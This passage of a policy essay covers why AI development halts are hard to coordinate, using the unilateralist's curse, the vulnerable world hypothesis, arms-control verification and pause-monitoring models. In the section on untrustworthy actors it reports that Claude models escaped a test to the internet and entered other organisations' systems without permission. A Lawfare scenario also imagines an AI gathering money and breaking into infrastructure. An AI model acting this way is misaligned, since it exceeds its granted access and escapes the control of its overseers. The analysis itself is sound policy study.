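*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse. The name comes from the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the item's value. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, reportedly saying that a few "could do little harm". Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large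 areas of farmland.

### The numbers

Suppose a step would be harmful, and each actor able to take it has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If N actors make their errors independently, the chance that at least one of them takes the step is

1 − 0.95^N

The chance that at least one actor is wrong is 5 percent for one actor, 23 percent for five, 40 percent for ten and 64 percent for twenty. Each actor's judgement is no worse in a larger group, but there are more chances for somebody to be wrong. If five actors decide by majority instead, the group goes wrong only if at least three make the same mistake, and the chance of that is about 0.1 percent.

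Real errors are rarely independent. AI developers hire from the same universities, read the same research and run similar tests, so if one overlooks a danger, the others may too. The middle column of this table is based on the assumption that half the time all the actors rely on the same evidence and reach the same judgement, and that otherwise they judge independently.

| Who decides | Independent errors | Shared half the time | Always shared |
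|---|---|---|---|
| One actor | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Any one of 5 | 23% | 14% | 5% |
| Any one of 10 | 40% | 23% | 5% |
| Any one of 20 | 64% | 35% | 5% |
| A majority of 5 | 0.1% | 2.6% | 5% |

The unilateralist's curse is weaker when developers make the same errors, but voting is then also less effective as a remedy. If twenty developers all trust the same faulty safety test, the chance that at least one wrongly goes ahead is no higher than with a single developer, and a majority vote is no more accurate than one developer's judgment.

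The 5 percent is arbitrary. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each actor's chance of misjudging the step depends on how harmful the step is compared with the usual size of people's errors. If the harm equals one standard deviation of those errors, that chance is 16 percent, and the chance that at least one of four actors takes the step is about 50 percent. If the harm is half as large, the chance that at least one of five actors takes it is 84 percent. If the harm is three standard deviations, that chance falls below 1 percent. So well-meaning people are much more likely to take a step that is arguably bad than one that is obviously terrible.

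This is reassuring only if people would recognize a terrible step before taking it. Stuart Armstrong, who also worked on the model of racing teams, doubts that they would. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), he points out that data on rare disasters is scarce, so people rely on models and reach very different conclusions. Estimates of the risk from superintelligence range from almost nothing to near certainty. If errors are three times as large, at least one of five actors will take the terrible step 58 percent of the time.

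AI development also consists of many steps. If five actors each faced ten harmful steps, with an independent 5 percent chance of mistakenly taking each one, the chance that somebody would take at least one is 92 percent. Each step would probably look like a slightly better version of a model that had caused no disaster, which makes it hard to know which one to refuse.

### Ways to lift the curse

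Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity. Under it, people who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, just enough that the group acts neither too often nor too rarely.

Decision-makers can start by sharing their evidence and reasoning. That may be enough, but people often still disagree after a full discussion, and sometimes releasing the information is itself dangerous.

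Actors can also discount their own opinions. An actor's decision to go ahead makes a difference only if all its peers have declined, and their refusal is a reason to think they noticed something it missed. In one version of the model, a lone actor should go ahead whenever the step seems worth more than zero. If there are two actors, each should go ahead only if its estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero. If there are four, the threshold rises to 1 standard deviation.

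A blog post, *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed*, argues that the curse applies only to people who don't reason this way. In its example, 15 scientists each have a private impression, right 75 percent of the time, of whether publishing a paper would do good. If they all just follow their impressions, somebody will publish a harmful paper 99 percent of the time. If they allow for one another's likely opinions, a scientist with a favourable impression should publish only about 15 percent of the time. By the post's formulas, a harmful paper then comes out 43 percent of the time, and a good one stays unpublished 18 percent of the time. That is much better but still poor compared with a majority vote, which would be wrong less than 2 percent of the time.

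The remaining approach is for people to defer to the group in what they do, even if they still disagree. They can obey existing laws and customs, hold a vote, or imagine how a vote would go. Even letting only the tallest person decide would remove the group's bias, though it wouldn't protect anyone from that person's mistakes.

It is hard to say who should vote on AI. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those capable of taking a step leaves out anyone who never acquired the ability because they thought the step was a bad idea. A vote among today's leading AI developers would include only people who have already decided to build. A vote also works only if the optimists respect the result, and a developer who is sure the others are wrong is the least inclined to do so.

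### The opposite fault

The same arithmetic works in reverse when any one actor can block a step. If the step is good and each of five actors has a 5 percent chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, there is a 23 percent chance that at least one of them will veto it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the Norse god Baldr. The goddess of the underworld promised to release him if everything in the world wept for him, but one giantess refused, so he stayed in the underworld.

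If any one government could veto a new AI model, mistaken vetoes would block many useful ones. A treaty that needed every state's ratification to take effect would have the same weakness, because one mistaken government could prevent a halt that everybody needed. The ozone treaty avoided this problem because it could take effect before every country had joined.

Some people think the curse has mostly been good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* lists people who did great good by acting without general approval, such as Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who made doctors wash their hands. It argues that people already face plenty of pressure to conform. Bostrom and colleagues concede that following their principle might have made history worse. They reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that the curse may have helped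 by offsetting too much respect for authority. An earlier version of their paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), adds that humanity's many gambles on science may have been one large gamble that happened to succeed.

For most inventions the critics are probably right, because society can usually abandon a bad one. Armstrong makes a similar point about institutions. A single city could perhaps afford to cool the planet by spraying sulphates into the stratosphere, but he thinks it is very unlikely to do so against the wishes of the rest of the world. In 2022 a tiny American company released a few balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Mexico, but the amount was far too small to affect the climate, and the Mexican government soon announced a ban. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he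 gives future AI as an example of all three.

### Weakest links and best shots

Whether one actor can spoil the outcome for everyone depends on how individual efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished between goods that depend on the smallest contribution and goods that depend on the largest. If each landowner on a low-lying island maintains a stretch of the sea wall, the island is only as safe as the lowest stretch. If several batteries fire at a missile heading for a city, one hit is enough to save the city.

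Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) applies this distinction to international problems. One country could deflect an asteroid for everyone. But smallpox had to disappear from every country before any country could stop vaccinating against it. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977.

A halt to AI development works only if every developer stops. If 99 developers stop and the hundredth builds the dangerous system, the other 99 have only delayed it. Safety research depends partly on the best single effort, since one team could discover a reliable method of alignment and give it to everyone, but every developer would then have to use it.

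Some evidence about weakest-link efforts is encouraging. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) predicted that people would free-ride least on weakest-link goods and most on best-shot goods, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. In the weakest-link case, a landowner who neglects the wall can't rely on the neighbours to make up for it.

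Group size matters a great deal, though. In 1990 John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published experiments in which each player chose an effort from 1 to 7, and everyone's earnings depended on the lowest choice. Most pairs who kept playing together settled on 7. In groups of 14 to 16, the lowest choice fell to 1 within a few rounds. The players could save only a little effort by shirking, whereas a developer that ignored a halt might gain enormously.

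### The vulnerable world

In his 2019 paper on the vulnerable world hypothesis, Bostrom compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, but people can't un-invent a technology.

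His main example is an imaginary history of nuclear weapons. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Suppose instead that anybody could make one from a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Governments could not remove all the glass from the world, and they could not keep the method secret forever because other physicists would rediscover it. Sooner or later people would destroy many cities.

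The "semi-anarchic default condition" that makes this possible has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99 percent of the population strongly oppose.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when national security is at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many are largely self-interested, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

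Changing people's motives would not help much. Bostrom estimates that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization if they could, might reduce the danger from easily made weapons by only 5 or 10 percent, because with some technologies one such person would be enough.

AI could be dangerous even if this group did not exist. A developer trying to cure cancer might build a misaligned superintelligence in the sincere belief that it was safe, whereas nobody destroys a city with a bomb by that kind of mistake. The unilateralist's curse therefore makes the hypothesis more worrying for AI, since even a well-meaning developer could cause the catastrophe.

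Bostrom argues that only extremely effective policing could protect the world from a weapon that anybody could make. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software analyzes the recordings and alerts officers to anything suspicious. At $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1 percent of world output. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question and does not say that the benefits of such a system would outweigh its dangers. But he warns that it would take years to build, so starting once the threat was obvious might be too late.

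Many readers found the proposed remedy alarming. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, regard it as a dramatic example of where uncritical thinking about security leads. They worry that a global security elite would pursue its own interests in humanity's name. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a tentative online essay, opposes worldwide surveillance because it would make permanent totalitarianism more likely. Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that oppression helps create the people the surveillance is supposed to catch. Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards kill her father. Ćirković would rather map possible technologies in advance and avoid inventing those that could destroy civilization.

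A more optimistic view of the urn is that technologies that make ruin nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely, even without stronger government. Nielsen (2023) calls this the Friendly World Hypothesis in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He held this view for most of his life but now has doubts.

Objections to surveillance are strong when it covers everybody. They are weaker for AI as long as a dangerous system requires a huge data centre, because inspectors could watch buildings and chips instead of people's homes.

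### He Jiankui's experiment

Many laboratories could use human gene editing, but nearly all scientists agreed not to use it to create babies. In November 2018 the biophysicist He Jiankui, of the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had used CRISPR, a cheap tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, to try to make them resistant to HIV.

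The norms against this were weak. Chinese government guidelines from 2003 forbade it but set no clear penalties. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit said such births would be irresponsible until scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. A 2017 report by the US National Academies was more permissive, allowing for future trials under strict conditions.

*The Untold Story of the 'Circle of Trust'* (Cohen, 2019) reports that the scientist's publicist listed about 60 people outside the study who knew or suspected something about the experiment. According to Cohen, the people he confided in included a Nobel laureate, some of those who wrote the National Academies report and at least one Chinese politician. Some criticised him sharply, while others welcomed his plans or did nothing. When the woman became pregnant, he emailed Stephen Quake, his former adviser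 at Stanford, under the heading "Success!", according to an article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. Quake replied, "Wow, that's quite an achievement!"

China's health commission and the scientist's own university said they had known nothing. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment* (2018) quoted Francis Collins, then head of the US National Institutes of Health, who thought that those who knew had an ethical responsibility to speak up. AP reported that Stanford later cleared three faculty members of wrongdoing.

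Hirshleifer's distinction may help explain the silence. A warning is a best-shot effort, because one call to the right official might have stopped the experiment, so each of the 60 could leave it to somebody else. Many may also have thought a private objection was enough.

The response to He Jiankui's gene-edited babies came after they were born. According to headlines in The Scientist, he had forged ethical reviews, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and a World Health Organization panel called for a registry of gene-editing research. China made implanting edited embryos a crime in 2021. When the biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos too, Russia's health ministry called the plan premature, and he did not go ahead. By the end of 2025, no other scientist had announced the birth of a gene-edited baby.

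The case shows how little everyone else's restraint matters when one laboratory goes ahead. It is not a pure example of the unilateralist's curse, because the scientist was ambitious and forged an ethical review, so he knew that others would object. He consulted other people, but he chose whom to tell and could ignore the critics. The norms kept gene-edited babies very rare. That is a good result for a technology that puts a few children at risk, but a halt on superintelligence might have to prevent even the first case.

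### How many could build it

The number of actors capable of building frontier AI depends on whom one counts. If only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google count, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of mistakenly taking a harmful step, the chance that at least one does so is 14 percent. Including everyone within about a year of them might bring the total to twenty, which would raise that chance to 64 percent. The true numbers could be very different.

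Each new generation of models has tended to cost more to train, which keeps the number of leading developers small. But the cost of matching any given model falls quickly. Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, it falls 64-fold in four years. If a dollar also buys 30 percent more computation each year, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $5.5 million in four years. Thousands of companies and universities could afford that. The cost might fall faster now that AI does so much of the research, or more slowly for small developers if some of the savings appear only in very large training runs.

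If AI becomes dangerous at some fixed level of ability, the number of actors who could reach that level will keep growing. If the danger comes mainly from being far ahead of everyone else, only a few actors will pose it. People who expect the second case can also argue that a small group reaching yesterday's frontier would face defenders with much better AI. That would be less true under a halt, because the defenders' AI would have stopped improving too.

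Open-weight models also increase the number of possible builders. A single developer can decide to publish a model's weights, and anyone can then download the model and remove its safeguards for a small fraction of what it cost to train. Training a much stronger model still takes a great deal of computing power. But once open-weight models can do AI research well, anyone who can rent enough chips will be able to use them in place of a research team. A halt would have to cover the release of weights before models reached that point.

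A halt would therefore be easiest to arrange while few actors are capable, which is also when the danger is hardest to prove. It would become harder to maintain over time. If governments limited only training computation, they would have to halve the limit every eight months, at the rate Ho and colleagues found, to keep the same model out of reach. The limit could fall more slowly if governments also stopped research into more efficient methods, but such research needs far fewer chips than a frontier training run and is much easier to hide.

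## Untrustworthy actors and the checking of promises

If every company and government able to build dangerous AI promised to stop, the halt would depend on them keeping their promises, and sceptics often say that some would not. A party might break its promise for several reasons, which call for different remedies. Inspectors may catch a government that cheats in secret, but they cannot stop a newly elected government from abandoning its predecessor's promise.

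### Four reasons to doubt a promise

A party to an agreement may want to break it. In the prisoner's dilemma between two AI developers, each gains most by rushing while the other waits, so each has a reason to promise to wait and then rush.

An actor may make a promise sincerely but be unable to bind whoever makes the decisions later. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) made this problem central to the study of conflict. Fearon asks why states ever fight, when they could agree on roughly the terms a war would produce and avoid the losses. One answer is that they bluff about their strength. Another is that a deal may require a promise that one side will later have no reason to keep, which Fearon calls a commitment problem.

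Suppose two states divide something that yields 100 this year and 100 next year. One has a 70 percent chance of winning a war this year but only a 30 percent chance next year, because its rival is growing. A war costs each side 10, and the winner of a war this year keeps the full yield of both years. Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 to the declining state and 0.3 × 200 − 10 = 50 to the rising one. Splitting the yield 70–30 in both years would give them 140 and 60, so both prefer the split. But next year the declining state could expect only 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20 from a war, so the rising state would have no reason to offer it more than 20. Even if the rising state handed over all 100 this year, the declining state would end up with 120, so it does better to attack now and expect 130.

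A country about to build superintelligence would be in the same position as the rising state, since nobody could hold the winner to a promise to share the benefits. Elections cause a milder version of this problem. In 2018 President Trump took the United States out of the nuclear agreement that President Obama had made with Iran three years earlier, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying.

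Some parties cannot control their own people. In 2004 Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment, confessed on television to passing nuclear technology to other countries and said his government had never authorised it. Many outsiders doubt he could have managed it without official help. AI developers also have to control their software. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Such agents could cause a company to break a promise that all its managers intended to keep.

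An honest party may also be unable to prove its honesty. Iraq secretly destroyed most of its chemical and biological weapons in 1991 but kept poor records of the destruction. For the next twelve years it failed to convince others that the weapons were gone, partly because Saddam Hussein wanted Iran to stay unsure whether Iraq still had them. After the 2003 invasion, American-led search teams found only old remnants.

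Inspection is most useful against secret cheating and for clearing the innocent. It is less useful against rogue employees, whose own government may not know what they are doing.

### How much trust a halt needs

Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) treats trust as a belief about what the other side wants. A trustworthy state prefers to cooperate if the other side does, as in a stag hunt, while an untrustworthy one would exploit the other's cooperation, as in a prisoner's dilemma. States can't directly see which kind they face, so a trustworthy state cooperates only if it thinks the other is probably trustworthy too.

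How sure a developer must be that its rival will wait depends on the stakes. In the stag hunt between two AI developers, each had to be 94 percent sure at a 60 percent risk of catastrophe, but only 58 percent sure at a 70 percent risk. To get from 50 percent sure to 94 percent, a developer would have to see its rival do something that a trustworthy rival is about 16 times as likely to do as an untrustworthy one. To get from 50 percent to 58 percent, it would be enough to see something that a trustworthy rival is 1.4 times as likely to do.

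Kydd argues that states can build trust with costly signals, which are gestures that a trustworthy state can make without giving up too much, but a state planning to cheat cannot. In December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by half a million troops and withdraw thousands of tanks from Eastern Europe, without asking for anything in return. A government that planned to invade Western Europe would probably not have given up the tanks it needed.

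Anthropic's six-week training delay is a small signal of this type. A company that meant to race could probably accept the same delay, especially since Anthropic's shares rose on the news.

### Why states refuse inspectors

A halt would need very little trust if inspectors could see everything, but states rarely let them. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman note that two rivals could both save money by building fewer weapons, and argue that the main obstacle to such a deal is monitoring. Monitoring has to reveal enough about a state's weapons to assure the other side that the state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security, and sometimes no amount of access does both.

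Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off at work in Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers in the Cold War. Those arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming in the past two centuries. In Iraq, UN inspectors wanted to enter the security services' buildings because they believed Iraq hid documents there. But these visits could also help an enemy find and attack the people who protected Saddam Hussein. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days, and the next month American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on the security services. Iraq did not let UN weapons inspectors back until 2002.

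AI developers would have similar worries. An inspector who reads a company's code to see what a training run is doing can also learn how to copy the run. The weights of a leading model are worth billions of dollars and fit on one or two hard drives. A list of a country's largest data centres would help a rival country plan an attack on them.

Some rules can be checked less intrusively than others. Under the Acheson-Lilienthal plan for atomic energy, inspectors would only have had to find a nation's enrichment plant, not learn how it worked. Similarly, checking a ban on very large data centres would be less intrusive than checking a ban on particular kinds of training inside them, though the data centre ban would also prevent a lot of harmless computing.

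### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, forbids states to develop, make or keep biological weapons, but it set up no inspections. A member that suspected another of breaking it could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention at once and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that made vaccines and other civilian products and also developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

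In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. The United States suspected the truth and said so in 1980, but the evidence was weak enough that some American scientists believed the Soviet account. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had found that account plausible, took a team to the city after the Soviet Union collapsed. They mapped the victims and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow zone that lay downwind of the plant on a single day.

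Insiders revealed most of the rest. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989, fourteen years after the treaty took effect. Ken Alibek, the organisation's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992, the year President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation. Yeltsin ordered the programme to end, but the military never opened its own laboratories to foreign visitors, so outsiders could not tell how far it obeyed him.

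American honesty had not helped much either. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, but Alibek writes in his memoir *Biohazard* that he and his colleagues had assumed this was a lie. He changed his mind when he toured American sites in December 1991 and saw how little was left.

Inspections might not have stopped the Soviet programme. Equipment that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow anthrax. When American and British experts visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991, Pasechnik had told them what to look for, and their hosts still denied everything. But a programme that had to be ready for visitors at any time would have been harder and more expensive to run. From 1995 states negotiated inspections for the treaty, and in 2001 the United States rejected the draft. It argued that the inspections would not catch cheats and would expose its biodefence work and its companies'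 secrets. These objections correspond to the two sides of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off.

### How AI companies have kept their promises

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting their weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. Scores ranged from 13 percent for Apple to 83 percent for OpenAI, and the average was only a little over half. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, the six members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, each scored at least 60 percent.

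The companies scored worst on protecting their weights, with an average of 17 percent, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. A zero could mean that a company protected its weights poorly, or only that it had not disclosed how it protected them. Companies have good reasons to keep their security private, so some of the low scores may belong to honest companies that offered no proof. The study attributes the uncertainty partly to the White House, which accepted vaguely worded promises and set up no way to monitor them.

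The companies' promises to pause have become more conditional. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed the company to pause training if its safety measures did not keep up with its models' dangerous abilities. OpenAI published safety rules the same year, and in April 2025 it added that it might relax them if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risk had changed and announce the decision publicly.

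Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it removed the general promise to pause from the third version of its policy. The new version separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now promises to delay development only if it believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense while competitors were pressing ahead. In return, the company promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models.

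Neither company broke its promise in secret. But anyone who counted in 2023 on Anthropic to stop alone would have been wrong, because the company could rewrite the policy when keeping it became difficult. This is Fearon's commitment problem inside a single firm. A conditional promise that the company will keep is arguably better than an unconditional one that it won't, but a promise to slow down if others do is useful only if somebody can check what the others are doing.

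### Ways to check limits on AI

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) asked how the United States and China could check each other's compliance. They assumed that both governments wanted an agreement and that either might put great resources into cheating.

Inspectors would start by finding the chips. They could visit data centres, count the chips there and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for hidden buildings, because only a few companies make advanced chips and anyone cheating can spread the work over many sites. A training run of 10^26 operations, a threshold that American rules have used, would take about 29,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips 100 days, running at 40 percent of their top speed. Six sites with 5,000 chips each could do it, and each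 site would draw around 7 megawatts, little enough to hide in an ordinary industrial building.

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing. A data centre could keep a record of its work, and inspectors could re-run a sample to check the record. They need to account for enough of the data centre's time that a forbidden run could not fit in the rest. The run above takes 2.9 million chip-days. A data centre with 100,000 such chips has 10 million chip-days in the same 100 days, so inspectors would have to account for more than 71 percent of its time. With a million chips, the figure would be more than 97 percent.

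| Method | What it can show | How ready it was in late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and leave cameras | Declared chips stay where they are | Ready, if governments let inspectors in |
| Chips report their own location | Roughly where each chip is, without a visit | Needs chips that resist tampering |
| Inspectors re-run a sample of the work | The data centre's records are true | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
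| Limits on data flowing between groups of chips | The chips can serve customers but not join a large training run | Needs small changes to existing technology |
| Tamper-proof processors attached to the chips | What each chip is doing, without exposing secrets | One version might take under two years |
| Whistleblowers and interviews with staff | Almost anything an employee knows | Ready |
| Satellites, spies and intercepted messages | Large undeclared sites, unusual purchases | In use already |

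The limit on data flows works because chips must exchange far more data to train a model than to answer customers. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate freely with one another but give the group only a low-bandwidth connection to the outside. They would not have to read any code, so the method reveals relatively little.

The methods in the last two rows need no new technology, but both have a mixed record. Pasechnik's defection did more to expose the Soviet biological weapons programme than ten years of suspicion about Sverdlovsk, but it took him fourteen years to come forward. Roughly 60 outsiders knew or suspected something about He Jiankui's gene-edited babies, and none of them stopped the experiment. Intelligence agencies can find a huge new power line more easily than they can tell what the computers it powers are doing.

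Scher and Thiergart concluded that most of the verification methods they studied needed years of research, but that governments could verify many agreements very soon if they allowed enough physical access. Two years of work may have brought some of the technical methods closer to being usable. These methods matter because they would allow checks without much physical access, which Coe and Vaynman found states most reluctant to give.

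### How long a secret programme would need

Catching a cheat is useful only if the others still have time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a 36-month pause between two countries, one of them six months behind the other. At first, the follower gets about 81 percent of its progress from what the leader has already discovered. If the leader stops, there is less and less left to pick up, so a follower that secretly carried on would need 12 months to catch up instead of six.

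Computing power keeps growing during the pause, however, and Gan assumes it doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more computing power. If the follower breaks out one year into the pause, it catches up in 8.6 months, and after two years it needs only 5.7 months. The gap in ability between the countries' models has not changed, but the leader has less than half as long to react.

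Gan then works out how much monitoring would deter cheating. Each country gets 2.5 if both keep to the pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that breaks out gets 3.2 if the other doesn't find out in time. If the other does, it restarts its own programme, and the cheat gets only 1.0. When the chance of detection in time is p, breaking out is worth

3.2 − 2.2p

This falls to 2.5 when p is about 32 percent, so monitoring can deter a breakout even if it would miss most of them.

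If inspectors find violations at an average rate of m per month, the chance that they find one within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). With 12 months to work in, they have a 32 percent chance when m is about 0.032. To keep that chance the same, m has to rise in inverse proportion to the time available. Monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will accept a higher cost than the 1.5 it gains from a pause, which keeps m below about 0.056. That rate is enough until month 18.9 of the pause, when the follower could catch up in 6.9 months. From then on, monitoring good enough to deter a breakout costs each country more than it gains from the pause.

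| Assumptions | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It can't start |

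Countries with similar computing power are the hardest case because the follower relies less on copying the leader, and its own research doesn't slow down when the leader stops. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying China is "probably many years behind" in chips. He has an interest in saying so, but if he is right, a pause could last longer now than after China catches up. An agreement that also limited new chips would slow Gan's clock, and the clock would stop if computing power did not grow at all.

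In the model, a one-sided promise can also increase the total risk. In Gan's earlier paper, a regulator kept one company's monthly risk under a ceiling. Here a similar ceiling cuts the risk from the leader's own models from 75 to 65 percent, but if the follower is racing, it raises the total risk from 80 to 97 percent. The leader slows down most near the end, when models are most dangerous, and the follower catches up then.

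Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. In the main example, a follower that broke out at the start would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would still finish first after its scheduled restart. So a breakout is worth 3.2 only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. Gan also counts only the resources that monitoring uses and leaves out the danger of exposing secrets to a rival.

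The threat to restart may not be believable either. When Gan uses the scenario's own figure of 80 percent for the risk from a race, the leader would rather keep waiting than race, so at first nothing deters the follower. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly. The agreement can then hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

A larger difficulty is that enough monitoring to deter a calculating government may not stop a reckless or mistaken one. In Gan's main example, a government that broke out of the pause anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. To cut that to 10 percent from the start, each country would have to spend about 5.2 on monitoring, over three times what it gains from the pause. If each spent the most it was willing to, inspectors would catch about half of breakouts in time. The countries would be willing to spend more if they thought a race was more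 dangerous, as long as they still thought it worth restarting the race when the other cheated.

### Evaluators, an accord and a hotline

Nobody had set up checks like these between countries by December 2026, but companies and governments took some smaller steps that autumn. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators' job is to confirm that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help judge the alignment of both the training process and the finished models.

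Embedded evaluators could provide proof of an honest company's public statements. They might also notice when its agents do something that its managers didn't intend. An evaluator who works for a nonprofit threatens trade secrets less than a competitor would. But evaluators inside Anthropic can't see what another company is doing, and a Chinese official has little reason to trust an American nonprofit's findings.

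Amodei compares the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, but that kind of supervision can fail. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, its supervisors had 31 unresolved warnings against it, about three times the average for similar banks, and had not made it fix the problems fast enough. The evaluators lack the legal powers of bank supervisors and are there because Anthropic invited them, so they could report that it had broken a promise but could not make it stop.

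The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on September 29, also provides for outside checks. As Mascellino describes it, each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and misalignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and bring in an external auditor to check again. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems they describe. The accord improves on the 2023 commitments, which provided for no monitoring.

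However, these auditors would report to the company's own board. Rivals, governments and the public would learn the results only if the company shared them. An audit can show that a company's controls work as intended, but not that it is developing AI at a safe pace, because the accord sets no pace. The accord is also only "morally binding", so a company that ignored it would mainly risk embarrassment.

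Four days before the accord, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical wording from the two governments, except that the White House wrote "SI", for super intelligence, where the Chinese government wrote "AI". They also agreed to hold regular talks on the technology's risks and benefits. In November Bessent said he expected the talks to cover ways of testing models before release, but neither government promised to slow AI development.

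Lawfare, a website on national security law, gives examples of how such a hotline might help. If a US military autonomous system malfunctioned or lost contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, the United States could tell China that the system's actions were unintended. Or China might learn that an advanced AI in a third country was accumulating money and trying to get into critical infrastructure, and the two governments might have only minutes to act together. In both cases the governments want the same thing and lack information, so a message could be enough.

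EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of mid-November, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what should happen after a warning. Existing channels have failed for simpler reasons. In February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

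Godek and Elmgren find in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* that talks between the two countries tend to last when they happen regularly, stay narrow and offer both sides something useful. Their model is an agreement under which the two militaries meet to discuss safety at sea. Regular reports could slowly build some trust, particularly if one government disclosed incidents the other would never have discovered.

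Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on November 19 that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Compliance would be very hard to verify, because a weapon that waits for a person's approval can look just like one that doesn't. In the interview where he announced the agreement, Bessent also said that keeping America's lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, AsiaOne reported. The hotline does not reduce that rivalry, and a government that had secretly broken a pause would have no reason to use it.

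## What it means to have only one try

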